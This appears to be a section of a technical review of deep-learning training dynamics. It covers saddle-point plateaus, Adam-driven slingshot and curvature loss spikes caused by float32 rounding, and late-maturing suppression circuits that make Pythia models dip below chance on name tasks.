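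$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \kappa\,\Gamma\,w^{\,r-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the product of the ordinary weights and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the correct output. The table applies this equation with $\kappa\Gamma = 1$ and counts the network as having escaped when $w$ reaches 0.1.

| Small layers | Escape time from a start of $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ |
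|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 - \varepsilon$ | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| 2 | $\ln(0.1/\varepsilon)$ | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| 3 | $1/\varepsilon - 10$ | 90 | 190 |
| 4 | $(1/\varepsilon^2 - 100)/2$ | 4,950 | 19,950 |

Halving the starting weights adds 0.7 to the wait when two layers are small, but roughly quadruples it when four are.

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the escape time scales the same way in full networks with smooth activation functions. For a fixed task, the escape time approaches a constant with one small layer, grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with two, and grows like $1/\varepsilon^{\,r-2}$ with three or more. Adding layers of ordinary size changes the time only by a constant factor. In a full network, $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging the results, so researchers can calculate it from the data before training.

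The proof relies on the layers growing together. In the two-weight network, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes because the contributions of the two gradients cancel, so weights that start equal stay equal. With a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ does change, by an amount that depends on $z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a neuron's input. For tanh at $z = 0.1$, this difference is only about −0.0007, so the layers stay almost balanced until the network has left the saddle.

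To test the theory, Rawal and DeWeese used runs with the smallest starting weights to fit one unknown constant for each number of small layers. Their predictions of escape times for larger starting weights were close for one to six small layers. Escape time was also inversely proportional to $\Gamma$ on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the task was to predict class labels. These predictions held when they replaced gradient flow with gradient descent on small batches.

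Features of the task can cancel each other in $\Gamma$. In one experiment, the network had to learn two features of equal size. It took longer to escape the saddle point as the researchers turned the features' directions towards cancellation, although neither feature became weaker. Predictions of the escape time based on $\Gamma$ were wrong by 0.8 percent on average, while those based only on the features' sizes were wrong by 38 to 49 percent. If the features cancel completely, $\Gamma$ is zero and the theory gives no escape time.

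Because these networks had a single output, they could grow in only one direction near the saddle, so all the features began to appear together, in proportions set by the data. Illusions like the flying salmon need several modes and therefore several outputs. The theory covers training only up to the first escape from the saddle, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether features separate into stages afterwards.

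### When the path ends in overfitting

A network can slow down near a good solution and then move away from it permanently. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) trained a network of two tanh neurons on 100 examples of the curve $2\tanh(x)$, which a single neuron could reproduce exactly. They ran gradient descent for two million steps, once on exact examples and once on examples with a little random noise.

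In both runs, training first stalled on a plateau and then slowed again close to the true curve. The network trained on exact examples kept improving, while the training loss of the one trained on noisy examples stayed almost flat near the true curve until the network eventually moved away to fit the noise. The early parts of the two runs were nearly identical, so they couldn't have been used to predict how each would end.

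Only part of this scenario has been proved. Maleknia and Sato show that, with noisy examples, the gradient at the true solution is almost never zero, so training cannot stop there. They also show that the best fit to the noisy data is usually unique, apart from swapping the neurons or flipping their signs, if the noise is small, the weights stay bounded and there are at least as many examples as weights. The route past two saddles is a conjecture supported by simulations. A saddle has zero gradient, so their proof rules out the true solution being a saddle in the strict sense once noise is present, although they describe it as one. Any saddle that slows training would have to lie near the true solution, not exactly on it.

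A semantic illusion and the onset of overfitting can look alike at first, because in both a measure gets worse while the training loss is falling or flat. The average loss on fresh examples helps distinguish them. In the linear network, this loss keeps falling during an illusion if the fresh examples resemble the training data, whereas it rises during overfitting. A rise does not prove overfitting, however, since in grokking the loss on unseen examples climbs for a long time before it falls. Overfitting is less likely in pretraining than in fine-tuning on a small dataset that the model sees repeatedly.

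### Large transformers trained with Adam

None of these theories covers a transformer trained with Adam. Saxe and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the formulas for linear networks stop being accurate once a nonlinear network leaves its early, nearly linear phase. Rawal and DeWeese's proof applies to fully connected networks trained on squared error. But they cite earlier work that found stepwise loss curves in vision transformers, so plateaus and drops also occur in networks the proofs don't cover.

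The structure of a transformer removes some saddles and keeps others. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a simplified two-layer version would multiply its input by $(1 + w_1)(1 + w_2)$. The gradient for $w_1$ no longer vanishes when both weights are zero, and small weights in one layer do not block learning in the next. Inside an attention head, however, query weights multiply key weights, and value weights multiply output weights, so each pair can have its own saddle. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that attention weights in a one-layer transformer at first receive far smaller gradients than the embeddings.

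Adam changes the timing because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the chain of single weights, a simplified optimizer that moved every weight by exactly 0.001 per step, in whichever direction lowers the loss, would take 90 steps to go from 0.01 to 0.1. It would take 90 steps whether two layers were small or four, so the steep dependence on the number of small layers would disappear.

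Real training uses batches, whose gradients are noisy. When the noise is much larger than the average gradient, Adam in effect divides that average by the size of the noise, and progress near a saddle can become slow again. The small transformers in Gopalani and Hu's experiments went through long plateaus with Adam, so adaptive step sizes do not eliminate them. The escape-time formulas cannot be used to predict how long a plateau will last in such a model.

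The worked example offers an explanation to test when a score drops. In Pythia 160M, the preference for the correct name fell below chance and then recovered while the loss kept falling. An output that depends on a strong mode and a weaker correction can follow the same pattern, but so can many other mechanisms. To show that this one was responsible, researchers would have to find the two computations inside the model and check that the correction forms later.

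## Slingshots and other loss spikes

Small gradients make training stall near a saddle point, but they can also lead Adam to take steps that are too large, because it enlarges its steps when gradients have been small for a while. One such step can undo much of what a network has learned and cause a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that usually subsides. Some spikes come from the shape of the loss function and others from rounding errors.

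### A cycle late in training

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, the task on which Power and colleagues had found grokking. They used Adam without weight decay. The network fitted its training examples by about step 300 and, as in the earlier work, generalized much later.

Once the network had fitted the training examples, the weights of its last layer went through repeated cycles that Thilak and colleagues called slingshots. In each cycle, the norm of these weights, or their overall size, grew rapidly while the training loss stayed close to zero. Then the loss spiked, the network misclassified examples it had long classified correctly, and the norm levelled off.

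They also measured how far each layer's features moved in a single step, relative to the features' size. The features hardly changed while the norm grew, and changed quickly at the spike. The flat part of the cycle therefore differs from the plateaus during which Naidu and colleagues found useful features forming.

Slingshots appeared in transformers, convolutional networks and even deep linear networks when the optimizer was Adam or a close variant. Thilak and colleagues saw none with ordinary gradient descent or with Adagrad, which scales its steps by past gradients as Adam does but doesn't discount older ones.

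The cycles depended on $\varepsilon$, a small constant that limits how much Adam enlarges small gradients. Lower values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ there were no slingshots, and the network still had not generalized after 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without regularization such as weight decay, grokking happens almost only at the onset of slingshots.

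This evidence did not establish that the spikes caused the grokking, because changing $\varepsilon$ alters every step Adam takes with a small gradient. The network also generalized about as well, without clear slingshots, when the researchers added weight decay or fixed the size of the last layer's features and weights. They suspected that the weights were flung out of sharply curved regions of the loss, but said they had no satisfactory theory.

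### How Adam sets the size of a step

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training. Common defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

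If the gradient stays the same for long enough, the size of the step becomes $\eta|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$. With $\eta = 0.001$, a gradient of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.000001 both produce steps of about 0.001. The step shrinks only when the gradient is close to $\varepsilon$ or smaller.

The averages $m$ and $v$ adjust at different speeds. If the gradient vanishes, $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,386 steps to halve with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and 27 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. If a large gradient returns after $v$ has decayed almost to zero, the first step with the default settings is about $3.2\eta$, because $m$ moves by a tenth of the new gradient while $\sqrt{v}$ rises to only about a thirtieth of it. Many weights may take a step of this size at once.

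### How a gradient rounds to zero

A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradients add up to 0.

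A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower this loss by scaling up its logits. The gap between the correct logit and the others therefore keeps growing, and eventually it becomes too large for the precision of the arithmetic. The usual format, float32, stores 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.00000012. Software normally subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid overflow. The correct class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and the wrong classes contribute so little that rounding can remove it.

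Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the example of three logits, 9, −9 and −9, where the first is for the correct class. After the subtraction they are 0, −18 and −18, and $e^{-18}$ is about $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$.

| Quantity | Exact value | Value in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
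| Gradient for the correct logit | $-3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Sum of the gradients | 0 | $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The wrong classes keep their gradients because float32 represents tiny numbers accurately unless they are added to 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. When they trained networks on modular addition without regularization, generalization stopped when the collapse began, and the collapse began earlier in float32 than in the more precise float64.

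Barron and colleagues put the threshold at 16.6. They measure the correct logit's lead as a margin,

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - \ln\sum_{\text{wrong } j} e^{z_j},$$

so that the wrong classes together add $e^{-m}$ to the sum. (This $m$ is unrelated to Adam's running average.) Float32 rounds to the nearest number it can store, so the addition has no effect once $e^{-m}$ is less than half the gap above 1. That gap is $2^{-23}$, and half of it is $2^{-24}$, which gives $m = 24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. The same calculation gives 36.7 for float64 and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large training runs.

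A slightly lower figure, about 16, is also used. It equals $23 \ln 2$, calculated from the whole gap instead of half of it, and applies to the difference between the correct logit and the highest wrong one alone. In the example, the correct logit leads each wrong logit by 18, but the margin is 17.3 because there are two wrong logits. In arithmetic modulo 97, with 96 equally unlikely wrong answers, the correct logit would need to lead each wrong one by 21.2 for a margin of 16.6.

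### From rounding to a spike

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces how Softmax Collapse, besides stopping learning, produces a slingshot.

The last layer computes each class's logit as the dot product of that class's weight vector and the features. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent never moves the average of these weight vectors, because the gradients for the correct and wrong classes cancel. When the correct class's gradient rounds to zero, the gradients for the wrong classes remain, and the average weight vector drifts away from the average feature vector. This drift changes the gradient for the features, so the features move away from the average weight vector. The two averages end up pointing in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow.

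Liu and colleagues proved that both averages grow by a factor of $1 + \eta r/\sqrt{K}$ per step, where $K$ is the number of classes and $r$ is the total probability on the wrong classes. At the rounding threshold, $r$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With 97 classes and a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent would need about 160 billion steps to multiply the averages by 2.7. Adam can multiply tiny gradients by up to $1/\varepsilon$, equivalent to a learning rate of 100,000. The same growth then takes about 1,600 steps, which would explain why Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots only with Adam and its relatives.

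Liu and colleagues tested this directly by switching a network from Adam to gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once its loss was exactly zero. The loss spiked at about the same time as it did under Adam, but the network did not recover.

The growth does not affect all examples equally. Those nearest the boundary between two classes move fastest, and eventually some of their margins fall back below the threshold. Their correct-class gradients then jump from zero to at least $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, while Adam's $v$ still reflects gradients of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Liu and colleagues calculated

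$$m = 1.46 \times 10^{-8}, \qquad \sqrt{v} = 2.7 \times 10^{-8}, \qquad \text{step} \approx 4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

In the last layer of a real network, they measured steps of about that size at the spike, compared with an average of about $10^{-5}$ just before it. The loss rose to the level of random guessing. The calculation matches the size of the steps at the spike but not the ones before it. By the same formula, a steady gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ would produce steps of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, about 23 times the average they measured.

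The proof also relies on simplifications, such as assuming that all examples of a class have nearly identical features. The interventions are stronger evidence. Computing only the loss in float64, with the weights still in float32, removed the slingshots. So did subtracting the average from each example's logit gradients, which makes them add up to zero again. Placing batch normalization, which subtracts the average feature vector of a batch, directly before the last layer also worked. Layer normalization did not help there, because it rescales each example separately and leaves the shared direction intact.

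On the image dataset CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four kinds of network. A fifth kind, ResNet18, had none, apparently because its $r$ shrank too quickly for the growth to build up.

The inflated average should push cosine similarity towards 1 without affecting effective rank or stable rank. The shared vector that may have caused the collapse in Gopalani and Hu's plateau experiments should have the same effect.

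### Whether the spikes help

Slingshots often came with better generalization, which is odd if a rounding error causes them. In Liu and colleagues' modular division runs, test accuracy also jumped at each spike and reached 100 percent after 500,000 training steps. One explanation is that the rounding error had stopped the network from learning and the spike let it resume. The spike would then help only compared with leaving the network stuck.

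Barron and colleagues tested this by correcting the loss. Their version calculates the correct logit's gradient as the negative of the sum of the other logits' gradients, so the gradients always add up to zero and the calculation never relies on the sum that rounds to 1. The slingshots disappeared when they used this corrected loss.

On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks averaged 94 percent test accuracy with the standard loss and 100 percent with the corrected one, and the corrected loss led to faster grokking with all five random seeds. A harder task, $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, was run without weight decay. Test accuracy rose to 61 percent with either loss. At about step 1,250, a spike cut it to 23 percent with the standard loss, but with the corrected loss it kept rising to 85 percent. In this run $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-16}$, which lets Adam enlarge tiny gradients far more than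 usual, so the damage may be greater than it would be with default settings.

These results contradict the idea that grokking needs slingshots. Barron and colleagues suggest another reason spikes appeared helpful in 2022. In a network with layer normalization before the output and no weight decay, a spike inflates the weights without changing the logits. Each later step is then smaller relative to the weights, much as if the learning rate had been lowered. Their argument is mathematical, and their reported experiments don't test it in this setting because they use weight decay or leave out that layer.

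The float32 threshold also explains part of the effect of $\varepsilon$. With weight decay, the margin stops growing at about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 18.4 for the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ and 16.1 for $10^{-7}$. The margin therefore grows just past the threshold with the default value and stops just below it with the larger one. Thilak and colleagues used no weight decay, so this limit on the margin did not apply to their runs. In those runs, a larger $\varepsilon$ would have prevented slingshots by restricting how much Adam could enlarge a returning gradient.

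Removing the spikes does not guarantee that the network learns. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, subtracting the average from the logit gradients gave only 49 percent test accuracy on addition modulo 31, while the corrected loss gave almost 100 percent. The subtraction makes the gradients sum to zero, but it leaves the correct logit with only a small part of the gradient it should have.

### Spikes caused by curvature

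A spike can also occur in exact arithmetic, when a step is too long for the curvature of the loss. On the curve $L = \tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 15$, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. With $\lambda = 25$, the factor is −1.5, so the loss grows 2.25-fold at each step. The loss grows whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 in this example.

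The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction. Its largest value, the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts a 2021 discovery that when gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step, sharpness first rises and then hovers around $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In this state, called the edge of stability, the loss wobbles from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

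Training can also overshoot by a wide margin and land somewhere flatter, which researchers call a catapult. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley. The two-weight network from the saddle-point example shows how a catapult can happen. When the correct multiplier is 1, the network's loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task, but the sharpness at such a solution is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so solutions with more unequal weights are sharper.

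Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the weights start at about 5.0 and 0.2, so that their product is 1.01 and their squares add up to 25. The loss starts at 0.00005, climbs to 8.2 at step 16 and falls to 0.003 by step 21. By then, the squares add up to only 12.9, well below the limit of 20, and the network converges. During the spike, the network moved from a nearly perfect solution that was unstable at this learning rate to a stable one, but the loss alone would show only a failure and a recovery.

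*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that loss spikes in gradient descent on small batches are also catapults. Smaller batches produced more catapults, and the networks then relied more on the features that mattered for the true answer and did better on test data. Unlike slingshots, these spikes themselves seem to have been beneficial.

Adam can produce a loss spike even when the curvature never changes. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on the curve $\tfrac12\theta^2$. Adam's stability depends on an adjusted curvature, which is the ordinary curvature divided by $\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon$. Momentum, the averaging in $m$, raises the stability limit from $2/\eta$ to $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. As $\theta$ approached the minimum, the gradient and $v$ shrank, which raised the adjusted curvature until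 it crossed the limit at step 782.

The gradient then began to grow, which should have raised $v$ and shortened the steps. But the gradient was still so small compared with $\sqrt{v}$ that $v$ kept falling until step 845, and the loss spiked in the meantime. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ responded at once and the loss oscillated only slightly. Lowering $\beta_2$ also made spikes less frequent in a language model with 187 million parameters.

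The same lag can follow a deliberate change to the training settings. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that enlarges the batch during training, reports brief spikes at each change. The learning rate rises along with the batch size, but $v$ still reflects the old gradients for a few steps.

Sharpness above the limit does not always lead to a spike, because the loss can keep falling in other directions. Bai and colleagues found that the curvature along the current gradient tracked spikes more closely. In one small network, the adjusted sharpness crossed the limit at step 179, but the loss did not spike until step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed it. In a transformer with 10 million parameters, a smoothed version of this curvature measure matched all seven spikes. However, the smoothing uses the value from the following step, so the measure can be used to confirm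 a spike as it begins but not to forecast it.

The measure also can't be used to predict how a spike will affect the network. In a small transformer, Bai and colleagues found four kinds of spike, and the curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all of them. After the first kind, training continued as before, and after the second, test loss improved. After the third, test loss stopped improving although training loss kept falling, and after the fourth, neither loss recovered.

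### Telling the two kinds apart

Both kinds of spike can occur in one run. Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network in float32 and saw spikes early and late in training. When they repeated the run in float64, the late spikes disappeared, but the early ones, which came while sharpness was still high, remained. A spike that still occurs at higher numerical precision is therefore unlikely to be a slingshot.

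In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) produced each kind separately by changing the loss function in small networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With cross-entropy, the loss became unstable in 32-bit arithmetic but stayed stable in 64-bit. With squared error, which involves no softmax, the loss became unstable because Adam's steps grew too large. Either a larger $\varepsilon$ or AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets the denominator shrink, prevented this.

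A larger $\varepsilon$ can stop both kinds of spike, so it is a useful remedy, but its success doesn't show which kind occurred. In both, $v$ has become too small for the gradients that follow. In a slingshot, a rounding error makes the gradients grow again, while in the other kind they grow because the steps overshoot.

Before a slingshot, many training examples have a loss of exactly zero and margins above 16.6, and their logit gradients no longer add up to zero. Before a curvature-driven spike, the adjusted curvature along the gradient rises past its limit. Ordinary sharpness is less useful here. Liu and colleagues proved that it falls towards zero as the predicted probabilities of the training labels approach 1, and they take this as evidence that curvature does not cause slingshots. But Adam divides the curvature by $\sqrt{v}$, which also shrinks, so the argument is incomplete without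 the float64 runs. With small batches, even accurate sharpness for the whole dataset can mislead, because each step responds to the curvature of its own batch, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains.

A single rerun may not be conclusive. According to *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026), the timing of spikes in language-model pretraining depends on both the order of the data and the starting weights, whereas ordinary fluctuations depend mainly on the order of the data. A small change in arithmetic might therefore move a curvature-driven spike without removing its cause. Float64 can also delay Softmax Collapse without preventing it, as van den Beemt and colleagues found with a ResNet18. Several longer runs at each precision would be more convincing.

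In both small networks, neurons began to "die" around the time of the instability, meaning that they output zero for every training example. The function each network computed also became simpler around the training images. Accuracy fell in the squared-error network. In the cross-entropy network, training accuracy held steady and test accuracy rose slightly, so accuracy gave no sign of the dead neurons.

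Late in training, rounding also made the cross-entropy network look more resistant to adversarial attacks than it was. These attacks are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. The attack searched for such changes by following the gradient of the loss, which Softmax Collapse had made uninformative. When van den Beemt and colleagues scaled down the logits before attacking, accuracy under attack was far lower.

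### Spikes in large language models

Slingshots probably don't explain most spikes in language-model pretraining. When Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. The other tokens still produced ordinary gradients, which should keep Adam's $v$ from decaying. Weight decay also limits the logits in most large runs.

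Low precision can also harm a language model by erasing small differences between large logits. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit does not change the model's predictions. But between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can store only whole numbers, so logits of 183.2 and 183.4 both become 183. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that Adam makes the average logit drift during very long runs. In their models of 28 million parameters, the loss eventually rose and did not recover. This happened sooner at lower precision, and not at all when they computed the output layer in float32, even though the logits still grew.

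In one study, skipping the batches that triggered brief loss spikes only postponed the next spikes, so part of the cause lay in the weights or the optimizer. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced the spikes.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to determine which mechanism causes spikes in large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, found that spikes continued late into training and were hard to predict from the size of the gradient. Curvature along the gradient might predict them better, but Bai and colleagues consider it too compute-intensive to calculate for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

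## When one circuit matures before the circuit that corrects it

Pythia 160M temporarily failed to choose between two names while its loss on ordinary text kept falling, with no plateau or spike, even around step 2,000, when the failure was worst. Dahiya and Blondin traced the failure to attention heads that copied the repeated name before another head had learned to suppress it. The two-mode linear network also went wrong because a correction came late. That explanation followed from equations, while the one for Pythia rests on experiments that changed one part of the model at a time.

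### A dip below chance

Each prompt mentions the wrong name twice and the correct name once. In one, Mary and John go to the store and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin used each sentence template with the names in both orders, so a model could not score well by always favouring the first name or the second.

Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct name gets the higher logit, began near 50 percent and fell to 31.7 percent at step 2,000 before it recovered. It also fell below chance in all nine further training runs of the same model, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. The low points in those runs ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 percent, with a mean of 27.7 percent. At step 2,000, the model preferred the correct name in only one of 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, so the sentence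 templates were not responsible for the drop.

Someone reading the model's output would not have noticed the dip, because both names were unlikely continuations. At step 2,000, the repeated name, which was incorrect, had an average probability of 2.4 percent, and the correct name had 1.2 percent. When the model always produced its most likely token, it gave neither name on 98.7 percent of prompts.

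### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find where in the sentence the error arose, Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the activations at the second "John" in three early layers with activations from a matching sentence in which a third person, Alice, gave the drink. At step 2,000, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so what the model computed at that position was harming its performance. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333, so the model now needed what it computed there.

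Replacing the activations with random numbers of the same overall size had almost the same effects, +0.920 early and −4.126 later. The early benefit therefore came from destroying the original content, not from bringing in another name. Random replacement helped at both stages at the first "John" and hurt at both stages at "Mary", so only the activations at the second "John" changed from harmful to helpful.

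To find the components responsible, they tested all 144 attention heads and selected 21 whose removal helped at the low point. On a separate set of prompts, they then replaced those heads' outputs with the heads' average outputs on sentences that repeated no name. They averaged over many names to avoid inserting one particular competing name. The logit difference improved by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. A stricter score, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, improved clearly at 160M and 410M, but the result at 1B was uncertain.

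That experiment shows that the heads did harm, but not that they copied names. To test copying directly, Dahiya and Blondin kept the prompt fixed and replaced only the information these heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read from a different name. In the 160M model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26, so the heads were copying whichever name they read.

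The improvement also depended on which heads were replaced. In another test on the 160M model, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing any of 200 comparison sets with similar attention and outputs improved it by at most 0.056. The evidence was weaker in the separately trained copy of the model, where the best comparison set did almost as well as the selected one.

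At the low point, a single direction in the activations distinguished repeated names from names that appeared once. Subtracting more of this direction steadily lowered accuracy, from 31.7 to 23.0 percent. If the direction had caused the error, removing it should have improved accuracy, so someone relying on a probe would have identified the wrong cause.

### The head that suppresses it

The correction came from a head that attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit. Dahiya and Blondin found it in the finished model, where removing it weakened the preference for the correct name more than removing any other head, and then traced it back through training. In the 160M model, the head's attention from the last position to the second "John" was less than 1 percent at step 2,000, 85 percent at step 3,000 and 93 percent at the end of training. Its direct contribution to John's logit at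 those three points was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22.

They then copied only this head's weights from the finished model into the model at its low point.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
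| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the eventual improvement | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead produced between −4.7 and 10.7 percent of the eventual improvement. The early head differed from the later one in more than strength. At step 2,000, it had not yet learned where to attend, so multiplying its output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3 percent.

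Suppression is only part of the mature mechanism. When Dahiya and Blondin removed the suppressing head from the finished 160M model, the logit difference fell by 2.66, but accuracy was still 78 percent. In the 410M model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 67.9 to 88.1 percent.

The evidence for this account is strong in the three Pythia models, because it comes from interventions on both mechanisms, but weaker in other models. In two GPT-2 models trained by other researchers, removing the head that would later become the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, but removing it at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51. The order of development was therefore similar, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether those models contained the same copying heads.

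### Tasks with and without a dip

The same internal reversal can occur without accuracy falling below chance. For example, one prompt gives 1723 as the year a war began and breaks off after the first two digits of the year it ended, "17", so the model should favour two-digit endings above 23. In all three Pythia models, replacing the activations at "23" helped at step 1,000 but hurt at the end of training. Accuracy at step 1,000 was below chance in the 160M and 1B models, at 32.0 and 26.7 percent, but 55.3 percent in the 410M model. Monitoring only for below-chance accuracy would therefore have missed the reversal in the 410M model.

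Accuracy dipped further on a test of factual recall than on the name task. Each prompt states the capitals of two countries, and the model must then give the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7 percent by the end of training. The head that later suppressed the competing capital had almost no effect during the dip, which fits the explanation that the correcting circuit matures late. Dahiya and Blondin did not look for copying heads in this task.

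There was no reversal in subject–verb agreement, where the model had to ignore a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Replacing the activations at that noun improved the score by 0.020 at step 256 and by 0.022 at the end of training.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why Pythia learns to copy before it learns to suppress copying. Suppression may be useful only once the model copies, or the order may come from the training text, where copying a name is often right.

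To test the second possibility, they trained small transformers on triples of symbols. In 90 to 98 percent of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these exceptions. In nine of them, replacing the repeated symbol helped at one checkpoint and hurt at the next. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce the pattern. The dip below chance is weaker evidence here than in Pythia, because chance in this task was only 1 or 2 percent.

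They also trained an eight-layer model on Wikipedia text and replaced some of the passages with name sentences. Without any name sentences, the model never learned the task. With 5 or 15 percent, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped to about 46 percent and then reached about 91 percent. With 30 percent, accuracy on unfamiliar names did not dip but ended at only 76 percent, even though the model scored 100 percent on the names it had trained on. Choosing the mixture without a dip would therefore have meant choosing the one that generalized worst of these three.

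Models do not always recover. Two small models trained only on web text came to favour the repeated name for long stretches of training. One had a logit difference of +0.141 after 200,000 steps and the other had −0.231 after 105,000, both far below that of the finished Pythia 160M.

### Heads that change jobs

The copying heads were harmful at first, but in the released 160M model the same group eventually helped the model choose the correct name. A score tied to particular heads can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model's performance on the task.

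Induction heads show this on a larger scale. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked them through ten checkpoints of each of three models with about a billion active parameters. The copying ability appeared early and remained, but of all the heads in the first or final circuit, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as much as to an average position. By the last checkpoint, these ratios were 3 and 1. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, heads joined the circuit but none left.

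A head that loses its original pattern may still matter. Xu found that some former induction heads came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer did any harm. Others came to detect repeated tokens, a step in the induction computation, and the model still depended on them. Heads involved in subject-verb agreement also changed in Pythia 1B, where a head in layer 13 gradually took over from one in layer 15 in carrying information about whether the subject was singular or plural, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*.

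### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes a change of mechanism removes the ability itself. In-context learning is the use of examples in the prompt to do a task without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this ability can appear during training and then disappear while the training loss keeps falling.

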